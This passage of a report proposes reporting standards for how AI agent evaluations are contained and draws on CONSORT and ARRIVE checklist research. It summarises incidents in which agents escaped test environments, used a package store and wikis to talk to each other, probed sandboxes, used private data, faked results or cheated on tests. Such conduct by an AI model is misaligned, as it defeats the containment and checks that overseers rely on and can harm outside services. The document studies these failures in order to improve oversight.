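The two organisations also chose their runs differently. UK AISI's 122 runs came from a single evaluation, which it examined because an alarm had sounded there. Anthropic's came from a sweep across many evaluations, most of which had no problems. An organisation that counts only the experiment in which it found a problem will report a much higher share of affected runs than one that counts a year of ordinary work.

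Anthropic's second search shows why such a figure may mean little. Dividing seven runs by 481 million transcripts gives about 0.0000015%, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July share. The share fell even though the company had found one more affected run and no model had behaved better. The second search included training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and subagent logs, so its denominator isn't a count of evaluation runs.

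The 8% also depends on how many runs each model had. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Even the Mythos 5 figure describes one difficult challenge, and some of its prompts were faulty. Earlier agents had also left traces for later ones, so the runs were not independent.

A reader could compare two experiments if each paper stated how many runs had a live connection, what its authors counted as out of scope, and how many attempts the controls blocked. Authors seldom report blocked attempts. Bouke examined 102 studies that test how safely agents behave, and only 23 distinguished, even partly, between attempts that the environment blocked and those that took effect. Blocked attempts are also worth reporting because they can give early warning. On 8 May, an agent failed to get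 out through OpenAI's package store, and other agents managed it by the end of the month.

### What 22 incident reports leave out

Most of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit occurred in testing, with 12 in evaluations and six in internal tests. Three more occurred in training or evaluation environments that reached public services, and one involved a deployed product. In 20 of the incidents, agents affected something outside the scope the operator had approved.

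Nine of the reports don't make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. This number is approximate because a second reader who coded the incidents independently agreed with the first on this question only 55% of the time. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a report implied an answer or gave none, which suggests that the reports are vague.

The omission matters because impossible tasks seem to push agents out of scope. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one of the other 700, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

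This doesn't prove that impossibility was the cause. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents probably spend longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them more effort. But Bouke counts six incidents, including UK AISI's, in which the task could not be completed within the rules, and Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it.

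The ten-item list doesn't ask about this, so an author could have answered every item fully without mentioning that no model had solved a fifth of the tasks. One more sentence would be enough, stating how many tasks the authors had confirmed to be solvable by the permitted route and how they knew. "Unknown" would again be a useful answer.

The list covers who could halt the experiment but not whether the agent could decline to continue. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task but couldn't because of a misconfiguration, and it tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. No other report in the audit states whether the agent had a way to stop. Bouke also cites an experiment on tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, in which GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for human review. Giving an agent a way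 to stop may therefore change an experiment's results as well as its risk.

The audit gives good reason to keep the list's question about contact between runs, which was previously based on inference. Seven of the 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had intended to provide, such as a package store or a public wiki.

Bouke's proposal for incident reports would add the number of agents, the type of boundary that failed, and the dates the incident happened, was detected and was disclosed. Most reports of incidents in evaluations don't give a detection date, so readers can't tell whether a group found its mistake in an hour or took months. In a case involving an Australian government statistics portal, OpenAI's agent acted on 18 June, the company detected this on 11 August, and the incident was disclosed on 24 September.

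The proposed categories need some refinement. Bouke finds "open egress", meaning an open route out of the environment, in 19 of the 22 incidents. The label covers Anthropic's accidental connection, UK AISI's deliberate one and the route that OpenAI's agents forced through a package store. A connection test would have caught the first. To catch the others, someone would have had to question an accepted practice in the second case and attack the package store before the agents did in the third.

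The 22 reports are not a complete count of incidents. METR has documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The totals differ at least partly because the two counts define incidents differently.

### What publication could have changed

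Reporting had the best chance of preventing the failures in Irregular's exercises. Testing the connection once before the runs would probably have stopped all four incidents that Anthropic found. A guideline would have deserved some of the credit if it had led the companies to do that test.

In UK AISI's case, fuller reporting could at most have changed opinion beforehand. If several laboratories had reported in 2025 that they gave hacking agents open internet access without monitoring them live, someone might have pointed out that newer models made this unwise. That process is slow, and it depends on readers who are less used to the practice than the laboratories are.

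The public record of 2026 contains one clear example of disclosure exposing another group's failure, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own transcripts. It took three days. But the announcement was an incident notice that described a specific event other companies could look for. A methods section published the following winter would have contained much of the same information, but Anthropic's connection would have stayed open for months longer.

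Neither kind of publication would have revealed the flaws in OpenAI's package store, which nobody at the company knew about until agents used them. Publication also would not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation run. The people who made that decision already had a warning, and they needed a rule for when to stop the evaluation.

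## How clinical and animal research built their checklists

Much of the ten-item containment list is inference, and the incidents of 2026 tested only part of it. Medical researchers have had longer to work out which details a paper needs. They began developing CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) after finding that incompletely reported trials tended to show more favorable results.

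### Two proposals become one list

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients get a new treatment, so that the groups should otherwise be alike. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1995 study in which Schulz and colleagues found larger reported benefits in trials that had not adequately hidden upcoming treatment assignments from staff than in trials that had.

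In 1994, two groups separately proposed standards for trial reports. One proposal, SORT, prescribed a rigid format, which failed when an editor and some authors tried it, according to Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*. Moher and the editor Drummond Rennie organised a joint effort, and Begg, Cho and colleagues (1996) published the result, CONSORT, in *Improving the quality of reporting of randomized controlled trials. The CONSORT statement*. CONSORT lets authors put the information wherever it fits in the article. Many journals also expect a completed checklist that gives the page for each item.

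The CONSORT group revised its list in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the 25-item 2010 version, it drew on a database of more than 700 studies. It split items that contained two questions because authors could answer only one and still enter a page number for the whole item. For example, an author could describe which patients were eligible but leave out where the trial took place. The containment item "network access, and how the authors verified it" has the same flaw and would work better as two items.

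The group also left out a question about on-site monitoring of the trial, for lack of evidence or agreement that the answer was useful. It dropped another question about how researchers had tested whether blinding worked, where blinding means keeping patients or staff from knowing who got which treatment. No evidence supported such tests, and the group doubted they were valid. A connection test can have a similar weakness, as the escapes through OpenAI's package store showed.

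The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. Authors now describe the planned treatment in the methods and the treatment patients actually received in the results. The 2010 list combined both in one item. This change is close to reporting an intended containment setting separately from a verified one.

### How one item earned its place

Suppose a doctor enrolling patients in a trial knows the next one will get the new drug. The doctor might hold back a frail patient until a place in the other group comes up, and the drug would then look better than it is. Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding each assignment until the patient has joined the trial.

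Page and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of how such features affect results. Most of these compared trials within the same meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of trials on one question), so that differences between treatments would not distort the comparison. Effects were measured by the odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. For a bad outcome such as death, a value below 1 favours the treatment. Across seven studies, the odds ratio in trials with inadequate or unclear concealment was on average 0.90 times that in trials with adequate concealment (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.97). An odds ratio of 0.80 in well-concealed trials of a drug would therefore correspond to about 0.72 in the others. This exaggeration of the benefit seemed larger for outcomes that depended on judgement.

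The effect does not appear everywhere. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* examined 46 meta-analyses and found no exaggeration on average (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.04). Some "unclear" trials were also properly run. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the protocols of some trials show that the researchers had concealed the allocation properly but hadn't reported it. A missing description is therefore a reason for caution, but not proof that the allocation was poorly concealed.

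In 2010 the CONSORT group reworded its checklist item on allocation concealment to ask for the mechanism, because it wanted the actual steps instead of "imprecise, perhaps banal, assurances of concealment". Writing "allocation was concealed" would not be enough, but an author could write that a central computer system assigned each patient after enrolment, or that staff used sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes.

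Sealed envelopes can fail to conceal allocation, so *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* advises investigators to make sure that the envelopes can't be read against a light and that staff open them in order, after writing the patient's name on the outside. In one of its examples of good reporting, the researchers lined the envelopes with foil and filmed each one while it was still sealed, with the patient's details showing. A second researcher later watched the films. The researchers thus reported both a control and a check on it. The statement "We used a secure sandbox" lacks this detail, much like "allocation was concealed".

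### ARRIVE and the housing of animals

ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) grew out of a survey for the NC3Rs, a British government-sponsored body that works to reduce and improve the use of animals in research. Kilkenny, Parsons and colleagues (2009), in *Survey of the Quality of Experimental Design, Statistical Analysis and Reporting*, searched for publicly funded British and American studies on live mice, rats and primates. They took the 271 most recently indexed papers that met their criteria and read a random 48 in more detail.

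Only 59% of the papers stated the study's purpose, the number of animals and their basic characteristics. 12% reported assigning animals to groups at random, and three papers explained how. None of the 48 explained how the researchers had chosen the number of animals. Among the 198 papers that gave this number in the methods section, 35% had a different number, an unclear one or none in the results.

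The survey's summary gives 86% as the share of papers that did not use blinding, but this figure covers only the 35 papers in which researchers scored results by judgement. It also counts papers that didn't report blinding as not having used it.

In *Improving Bioscience Research Reporting*, Kilkenny, Browne and colleagues (2010) published a list of 20 reporting items modelled on CONSORT. A working group of researchers, statisticians and journal editors agreed on the broad content at a one-day meeting in June 2009, then consulted other scientists and funders. One item covers housing and husbandry, including cage type, number of cage companions, temperature, light cycle and food. In *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018) used 13 checks to judge whether a paper had met this item.

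More than 1,000 journals endorsed ARRIVE, but most papers still omitted important details, and journals probably lacked the staff to check every item. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) therefore divided a revised list of 21 items into two sets. The "Essential 10" are the minimum for every paper, and journals can add the other 11, the "Recommended Set", over time. Experts from 19 countries ranked the items by how much each helps a reader judge whether the findings are reliable.

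Housing and care and monitoring both ended up in the Recommended Set. The care and monitoring item covers harm to the animals, what the researchers did to reduce suffering, and how often they checked for signs of it. It also covers "humane end points", the signs at which researchers step in to end an animal's suffering. Authors who set no humane end points should say so.

These details ranked lower largely because of the question the experts had to answer. A panel that ranked containment details the same way would probably put network access near the top, since it can change a score, and the stop rule near the bottom. But people whose systems an agent might attack would care a lot about the stop rule. The panel could instead rank each item twice, once for its effect on results and once for its importance to outsiders, and keep an item in the core if it scored highly on either.

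### The usual steps

*Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) recommends a procedure, which the CONSORT group followed for its 2025 revision. The main steps are similar in most guidelines.

| Step | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence review | Look for existing guidelines and for studies of which omissions matter | CONSORT 2025: a literature review and a database of evidence on bias |
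| Long list | Turn the evidence and suggestions into candidate items | CONSORT 2025: possible changes to the 2010 list |
| Delphi rounds | Ask a large group to vote anonymously, more than once | CONSORT 2025: 317, 303 and 290 people in three rounds |
| Consensus meeting | Settle disagreements with a smaller group | CONSORT 2025: 30 experts over two days |
| Piloting | Have authors try the draft on real manuscripts | ARRIVE 2020: researchers writing up animal studies |
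| Explanation document | Give the reason for each item, with model answers | CONSORT and ARRIVE |
| Endorsement | Persuade journals to recommend the guideline | CONSORT: more than 400 journals by 2010 |

In a Delphi survey, participants vote, see how the group voted, and then vote again. Because they vote anonymously, a senior professor has less influence than in a meeting. In the CONSORT survey, participants rated how much they agreed with including each item on a five-point scale, and could comment or suggest new items. Polls at the later meeting were also anonymous but only advisory, and a small executive group worked out the final wording.

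A Delphi survey measures agreement, and experts can agree on a mistake. In early 2026, many AI evaluators would probably have voted to accept open internet access. The CONSORT survey included 17 patient representatives among its hundreds of participants. A containment survey could similarly include people who run the services that agents might reach, such as maintainers of open-source software.

The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research) helps researchers find and use these guidelines. It dates from 2006 and offers a database, training, and resources for authors, editors and reviewers. The database listed 468 guidelines in 2022, according to *Ten simple rules for good research practice*. *Preferred Reporting Items for Overviews of Reviews (PRIOR)* explains that EQUATOR also encourages developers to register guidelines that are still in development, so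 that two groups don't unknowingly duplicate work. But EQUATOR mainly covers research on people and pre-clinical research on animals, according to *Reporting guidelines for oncology research*. A general guideline for AI agents would therefore probably need to be listed elsewhere.

*Methodology and reporting quality of reporting guidelines* reviewed 60 health reporting guidelines published since 2010 and found that only 58% of the developers had reviewed the literature. More than 30% of the guidelines reported no consensus process. A containment checklist could therefore be called a reporting guideline even if its developers had done neither, so they should publish how they chose the items.

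### Medical guidelines for AI

Medical researchers have adapted several of their guidelines to AI. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomised trials of AI systems, and its companion SPIRIT-AI, from the same year, covers the protocols researchers write before those trials. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, including the version of the algorithm, how staff handled poor-quality input data, how the output affected decisions, and any analysis of errors. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients. Authors report how they looked for malfunctions and risks to patients, and whether they changed the system during the study. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, covers studies of language models in healthcare, and its items include the model version and prompts.

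None of the four checklists seems to have an item on sandboxes, network access or credentials. The closest is probably CONSORT-AI's item on how researchers fitted the system into the trial setting, where an author could mention a network connection. The omission made sense for systems that give predictions or text to a clinician who decides what to do, but it makes less sense for agents that use tools themselves. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provisionally identified 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers evaluated safety less consistently than task performance.

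In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (November 2026), Jiang and Colditz applied an existing checklist to AI agents. They used STROBE, a 22-item guideline for observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning them a treatment. They followed 200 agents, built on nine models, as each worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. They told every agent which files it needed, but neither told it to open the others nor forbade it from doing so.

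Jiang and Colditz defined "curiosity" as opening an unneeded file in the task folder, and "probing" as going beyond the folder. Probing included searching the system, trying something the environment blocked, and using private information the agent had found. Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks (18%). An agent that had already been curious during a task had about twice the odds of later probing, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.08 to 3.55).

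A probing rate depends partly on the sandbox. An agent can use private information only if the sandbox contains some, and a stricter sandbox gives it more blocked actions to try. In the main text, Jiang and Colditz describe the sandbox as resembling an ordinary computer, with a code interpreter, a shell for typing commands, and a notebook that carries an agent's notes from task to task. They don't say there whether the agents could reach the internet. They leave the details to the supplementary protocols and plan to release the sandbox, harness and full logs on publication, which is more than many authors offer.

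They nevertheless marked all 22 checklist items "Addressed", including two with notes that the text still needs changes. STROBE's item on setting covers places and dates, which is sensible for a study of nurses or factory workers, but the authors could satisfy it without describing any limits on their agents. Adding a few containment questions to STROBE would fix this more easily than writing a new guideline for observational studies of agents.

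### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Network access, like allocation concealment, can change a result without leaving any sign in the final figures, and an author can describe either in a sentence or two. Cursor measured a drop in scores under a stricter harness. This is the same kind of evidence that got allocation concealment onto the checklists, although it comes from one company's test of one model.

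Agent researchers could collect such evidence more easily than medical researchers did. To study concealment, statisticians had to compare hundreds of trials that also differed in other ways. An AI laboratory can run the same model on the same tasks with and without internet access, changing nothing else. It could test the wording of the rules or the shared package store in the same way. Researchers would learn more about which details affect scores from a few such experiments than from another round of expert voting.

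The comparison with animal housing also works fairly well. Cage companions correspond to contact between runs, humane end points correspond to the stop rule, and unexpected harm corresponds to out-of-scope actions. But a sandbox has to protect people outside the experiment, while a cage mostly protects the animal and the experiment. Animal experiments also generally need approval, which is based on weighing the harm to the animals against the benefits to society. The CONSORT group could leave ethical approval off its 2010 list partly because funders already enforced it strictly. Agent experiments often face no such review, so there is more reason for a containment list to include questions about safety.

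The timetable is the most obvious mismatch. The CONSORT and SPIRIT groups agreed to work together in January 2020 and published in April 2025. UK AISI stopped treating open internet access as standard within about three months of its July incident. A containment guideline that took five years would describe sandboxes and practices that few people still used. The first ARRIVE list took only a year from the working group's meeting to publication, so a faster process is possible, though it would involve less consultation.

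Questions that don't depend on a particular technology would help a checklist last longer. Some clinical trials conceal treatment allocation with web systems and others use envelopes, but the same checklist question applies to both. Likewise, "What could the agent reach, and how did you check?" would make sense for sandboxes that nobody has built yet. The checklist's developers could keep the questions stable and update the example answers in the explanation document every few months.

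The lack of evidence is a harder problem. If a containment panel were as strict as the CONSORT group was about on-site monitoring in 2010, it would probably reject several of the ten items. For example, no study seems to show that an agent scores differently in a virtual machine than in an ordinary container. But the type of barrier is on the list mainly because of what happens if an agent escapes, so bias in the results is the wrong test for including it. Incident reports are more relevant, though they support some items better than others. Bouke's audit supports the question about contact between runs, but none of the four failures examined earlier began with an agent breaking through the barrier between a container and its host.

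A first version could state whether each item is based on a measured effect, a documented incident or only the panel's judgement. Items based only on judgement could expire after a year unless someone had found evidence for them.

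## Whether checklists and journal rules improved reporting

Agent researchers can model a containment checklist on CONSORT and ARRIVE, but it will be of little use if authors ignore it. Medical researchers have studied several ways for journals to get authors to follow guidelines, in some cases through trials that randomised manuscripts. Journals can recommend a guideline, ask authors for a completed checklist, require one, or have someone compare the paper with the guideline and tell the authors what is missing. Recommending a guideline or asking for a checklist has achieved little on its own. The evidence for the two stricter approaches is more encouraging, but it comes mainly from one publisher's journals and one very small trial.

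### How researchers measure compliance

Many guideline items cover several facts, so researchers first turn them into questions with definite answers. For example, Leung and colleagues split ARRIVE's item on study design into four questions: whether the paper gives the number of groups, whether it mentions randomisation, whether it mentions blinding, and whether it makes clear if the comparison is between single animals or groups. They counted the item as fully reported only if the answer to every applicable question was yes. Questions that don't apply to a study, such as the type of bedding for zebrafish, don't count toward its score.

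In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) turned ARRIVE's 20 items into 38 subitems, and those into 108 questions. Two people answered the questions for each paper without seeing each other's answers or knowing how the journal had handled the manuscript. A third settled disagreements. Before starting, volunteers had to score at least 80% overall against model answers on three practice papers in a row, with no mistakes on the subitems most closely tied to bias. Of the 360 people who registered, 47 finished the training.

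Even trained raters disagree about some questions. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, κ = (*o* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *o* is the share of papers on which two raters agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater answers yes for a random 90% of papers, they will agree on 82% of all papers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa will be zero. In Hair and colleagues' trial, kappa was 0.90 for whether the title named the species, but −0.03, slightly worse than chance, for whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test.

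A containment question such as "Does the paper name the type of sandbox?" would probably get high agreement, while "Does the paper describe adequate monitoring?" might not. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) recommends that checklist developers measure agreement on every item, because low agreement may mean an item needs rewording or more explanation.

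Researchers can report the average share of items that papers met or the share of papers that met every item, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose a checklist has 20 independent items and authors report each one 90% of the time. The average paper then meets 90% of the items, but only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of papers meet them all. With 38 items, the figure falls below 2%. Real items aren't independent, since an author who is careful about one is often careful about others, so more papers would be complete than this calculation suggests.

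The number of papers that report every item can stay at zero even while reporting improves a great deal, and the average can be fairly high even if nearly every paper omits the same important item. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* examined 127 trial reports, which met 52.4% of CONSORT items on average. Of these reports, 94.5% adequately stated their objectives and hypotheses, but only 3.1% explained how the randomisation was implemented. Anyone assessing a containment checklist should therefore publish the reporting rate for each item as well as an average.

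### Recommending a guideline

The largest body of evidence is about CONSORT. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations, which covered 16,604 trial reports. The review compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not on 27 outcomes, most of them single checklist items. Endorsing journals did better on 25 outcomes, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1% level.

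Allocation concealment was one of the five. Papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If, for example, 30% of papers in other journals described it adequately, about 54% of papers in endorsing journals would, and nearly half still would not.

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised trial. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more experienced authors, so their papers might have been better anyway. Turner and colleagues used a broad definition of endorsement, ranging from a supportive editorial to a compulsory checklist, and couldn't find out which journals checked what authors submitted. Three of the five authors led the CONSORT group, though they acknowledged that journals had put their endorsements into practice only weakly.

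Leung and colleagues' study of ARRIVE makes a cleaner comparison because it includes papers from before the guideline existed. They examined 236 papers on anaesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare, from five journals that came to support ARRIVE and two that did not. In 2009, the average paper in the first group fully reported 55.3% of items, compared with 51.8% in the second. By 2015, the figures were 60.5% and 60.2%. Reporting improved in both groups, and if anything slightly more in the journals that didn't support ARRIVE. Seven journals in a narrow field are too few to be conclusive, but the confidence interval makes it unlikely that supporting journals were more than about four percentage points ahead in 2015.

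More detailed instructions to authors may not help much either if nobody enforces them. After a 2016 audit drew attention to poor statistics in the *Journal of Neurophysiology*, the society that publishes it updated its instructions twice. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* audited 580 papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that several practices had not improved or had become worse. For instance, 60% of the papers still misused the standard error of the mean, which can make data look less variable than they are.

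### Asking authors for a checklist

Hair and colleagues tested a stronger measure at *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts about live animals either to the usual handling or to a request for an ARRIVE checklist. The journal told authors in the second group that their manuscript could not advance until they completed the checklist, giving the page number for each item. If they didn't, the journal reminded them once and then let the manuscript advance. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the trial.

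The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the group with usual handling and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, but the full text and the size of the two groups show that this is a misprint.)

None of the 672 papers met every item. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant subitems with usual handling and 39.5% with the checklist request. Of the 38 subitems, only husbandry showed a statistically significant improvement, with 52.1% of papers meeting it under usual handling and 74.1% with the request. The requests also increased the median time in the journal's office from six days to nine.

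The checklist may have had smaller benefits that the trial could not confirm. Hair and colleagues required stronger evidence for each subitem because they tested so many, and they designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%. In an exploratory analysis, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% in the other group. Sample size calculations appeared in 7.6% and 3.5% of papers, respectively. Reporting of blinding hardly differed, at 19.2% and 18.8%. Only 31 of the 332 papers lacked a checklist, and the pattern was similar without them, so the weak result wasn't due to authors ignoring the request.

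Reporting of husbandry may have improved because the details are easy to add. Authors can look up the animal house's temperature and light cycle after the experiment. In an agent paper, the type of sandbox and the model version would be just as easy to add late. But if nobody tested the network connection before the runs, the authors can't supply that result afterwards.

### Ticked boxes that the paper doesn't bear out

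Authors can also complete a checklist without making the paper match it. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, compared checklists with papers for 12 randomly selected trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a special version of CONSORT for their design or treatment, and none of their authors had used it. For the other six, the researchers examined six important items, and only one paper matched its checklist on all of them.

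In one of the mismatches, the authors ticked allocation concealment but wrote only that they made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked a card blindly for each participant. Readers can't tell from this whether staff could have known or changed the order before the test began.

Twelve trials are a tiny sample, but animal research shows similar signs. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) examined 250 papers from 2018 that each had at least one author at a Danish university. Eighteen papers claimed to have followed ARRIVE, but none came close to full compliance. Three included a checklist, but the checklists were inconsistent with the papers. Some information about the animals' health and welfare was missing or marked "not relevant".

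Blanco and colleagues suggest that some authors misunderstand the items. CONSORT's 2010 question on blinding began with "If done", which authors could take to mean that they needn't mention blinding if there was none. A containment question about monitoring "if any" would have the same fault. Blanco and colleagues also think that a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors and reviewers. Supporters of inspection have the same worry about containment forms. The mismatches fit this explanation, but they don't show what editors and reviewers were thinking.

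### The Nature journals' compulsory checklist

In May 2013, the Nature journals began to require a ten-item checklist from authors revising life sciences papers. Authors had to declare whether they had taken certain precautions against bias and show where in the paper they had reported this. The publisher also removed length limits on methods sections, according to *Two Years Later* (Baker, Lidster and colleagues, 2014).

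*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* compared Nature journal papers submitted before and after the change, and matched each one with a paper on a similar topic from another publisher. Raters scored 879 papers with the dates and authors' names removed. The main test was whether papers on live animals addressed random assignment, blinding, sample size calculations and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. In the Nature journals, papers covering all four rose from none of 203 to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, one of 164 did so before the change and one of 189 after it.

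The improvement looks much larger item by item.

| Subject | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 10% | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 4% | 64% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | 12% |

If the four items were independent, about 8.5% of papers in the Nature journals would have covered them all, based on the "after" figures (0.68 × 0.63 × 0.64 × 0.31). The real share was nearly twice that, so good reporting clustered in the same papers. The share covering all four could not have been much above 31%, because only 31% of papers dealt with exclusions.

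This was an observational study, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement. Editors and reviewers probably paid more attention to reporting at the same time. Few of the comparison papers came from journals that resemble *Nature*, so a similar journal without the policy might have improved too. The researchers did not see the completed checklists, so they could not tell whether editors had let incomplete papers through or had judged them more generously than the raters did.

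The policy did not improve everything. Among papers on cell and tissue experiments, the share that covered all four subjects rose only from zero to 3.3%. The share of animal papers that gave the animals' sex rose from 36% to 52%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. *The male default prevails in biomedical research* found that *Nature*'s compulsory reporting summary had still not led to consistent reporting of sex in the journal's 2025 papers, more than a decade after the policy began. Some of *Nature*'s sister journals had introduced stronger prompts and reviewing practices from 2022, but *Nature* had not.

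### Reminders, specific requests and writing tools

Journals could check papers inexpensively by having peer reviewers do it. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. Reviewers in the intervention groups received an email that briefly explained ten important and often neglected items and asked them to check the manuscript and request any that were missing.

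In the first trial, seven medical journals published 243 of the manuscripts. The published papers adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. In the second trial, *BMJ Open* published 178 trial protocols, and the figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it. The confidence intervals include gains of up to eight percentage points in the first trial and six in the second, but also small losses.

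At the same journal, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had more success by asking authors directly for changes. A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked 12 manuscripts for eight important items, using the authors' own checklists to find the relevant passages. The student then wrote a report for the authors with precise requests and examples of good wording. For instance, the student asked authors to specify who was blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind. The editor sent the report with the reviewers' comments. Another 12 manuscripts went through ordinary review.

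After the first round of review, the manuscripts that the student had checked adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the others. The gain was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58) after adjusting for how complete the manuscripts were initially. Authors revised nine of the 12 checked manuscripts, and six of those nine then adequately reported all eight items.

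The trial was very small, and the journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate what those would have scored. The benefit disappears under the least favourable assumptions, but these are unlikely. Among the 18 manuscripts that authors revised, the gain was 1.75 items.

Each check took an average of 87 minutes. At the time of Hair and colleagues' trial, *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 papers on live animals a year. Checking eight items in each paper at that pace would take about 7,250 hours, roughly a year's work for four people.

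Software could instead help authors while they write. In a trial of COBWEB, a writing aid based on CONSORT, students wrote up parts of a trial report from a published protocol. Those who used the aid reported more, though they were working in an organised writing session. WebCONSORT, a later tool, combined the versions of CONSORT that applied to a trial into one checklist for authors revising a manuscript. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* compared it with a tool that only produced a flow diagram. WebCONSORT had no beneficial effect, according to Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*.

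Struthers and colleagues tried to reach authors earlier. They gave 65 authors a document template with the guideline's items built in, and another 65 a recommendation to use the right guideline. Only 37 of the 130 sent back a finished manuscript. Those with the template fully reported 57% of items and the others 50%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 18.4), so the template may help a lot or not at all. Counting partly reported items as reported raised the scores to 75% and 71% and narrowed the gap.

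### Language models as checkers

Checking papers by hand is slow, even for researchers. In the study of the Nature journals, 35 people took 17 months to score the papers and settle their disagreements. A language model can read a paper in seconds, so several groups have tested whether one could do the checking.

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) compared models' answers with a reference set of 150 published trials, without giving the models worked examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was among the weaker ones, with a macro F1 score of 0.521. An F1 score measures how well a model identifies one category, such as unreported items, and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Macro F1 is the average across categories, with each weighted equally. Equal weighting matters because omissions may be rare. If authors report 90% of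 items, a program that marks every item as reported is right 90% of the time but finds no omissions, and its macro F1 is only 0.47.

The researchers concluded that models could help with a first screening because they were good at recognising items that authors had reported well. Editors, however, mostly need to notice what is missing. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so its score is a poor guide to what automated checking can do now. A journal could test a current model on papers that trained raters have already scored.

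Journals would also need to know whether different models apply the same standard, because if they don't, switching models could change which papers pass. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared how ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 20 trials on 37 points. Agreement wouldn't prove the models right, since they could all miss the same omission.

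Authors can use language models too. *CheckSupport* (2026) presents a tool that uses a locally run model to select the appropriate checklist and fill it in. This could prevent mistakes like using the wrong version of CONSORT, as six groups did in Blanco and colleagues' 2018 sample. But filling in a checklist faster doesn't make the paper more complete, and a model that rewrites the text may even remove details. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* cites a study in which a GPT model wrote new abstracts from full trial reports. Readers found the new abstracts easier to read than the originals, but the new ones followed CONSORT much less closely.

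Automated checking might be more useful for agent papers than for clinical trials, because much of the underlying evidence is also text. Where researchers release their configuration files and logs, a model could compare these with the paper and flag contradictions, such as "no internet access" in the paper when the configuration file allows outgoing connections. No study seems to have tried this yet.

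### Did better reporting lead to better conduct?

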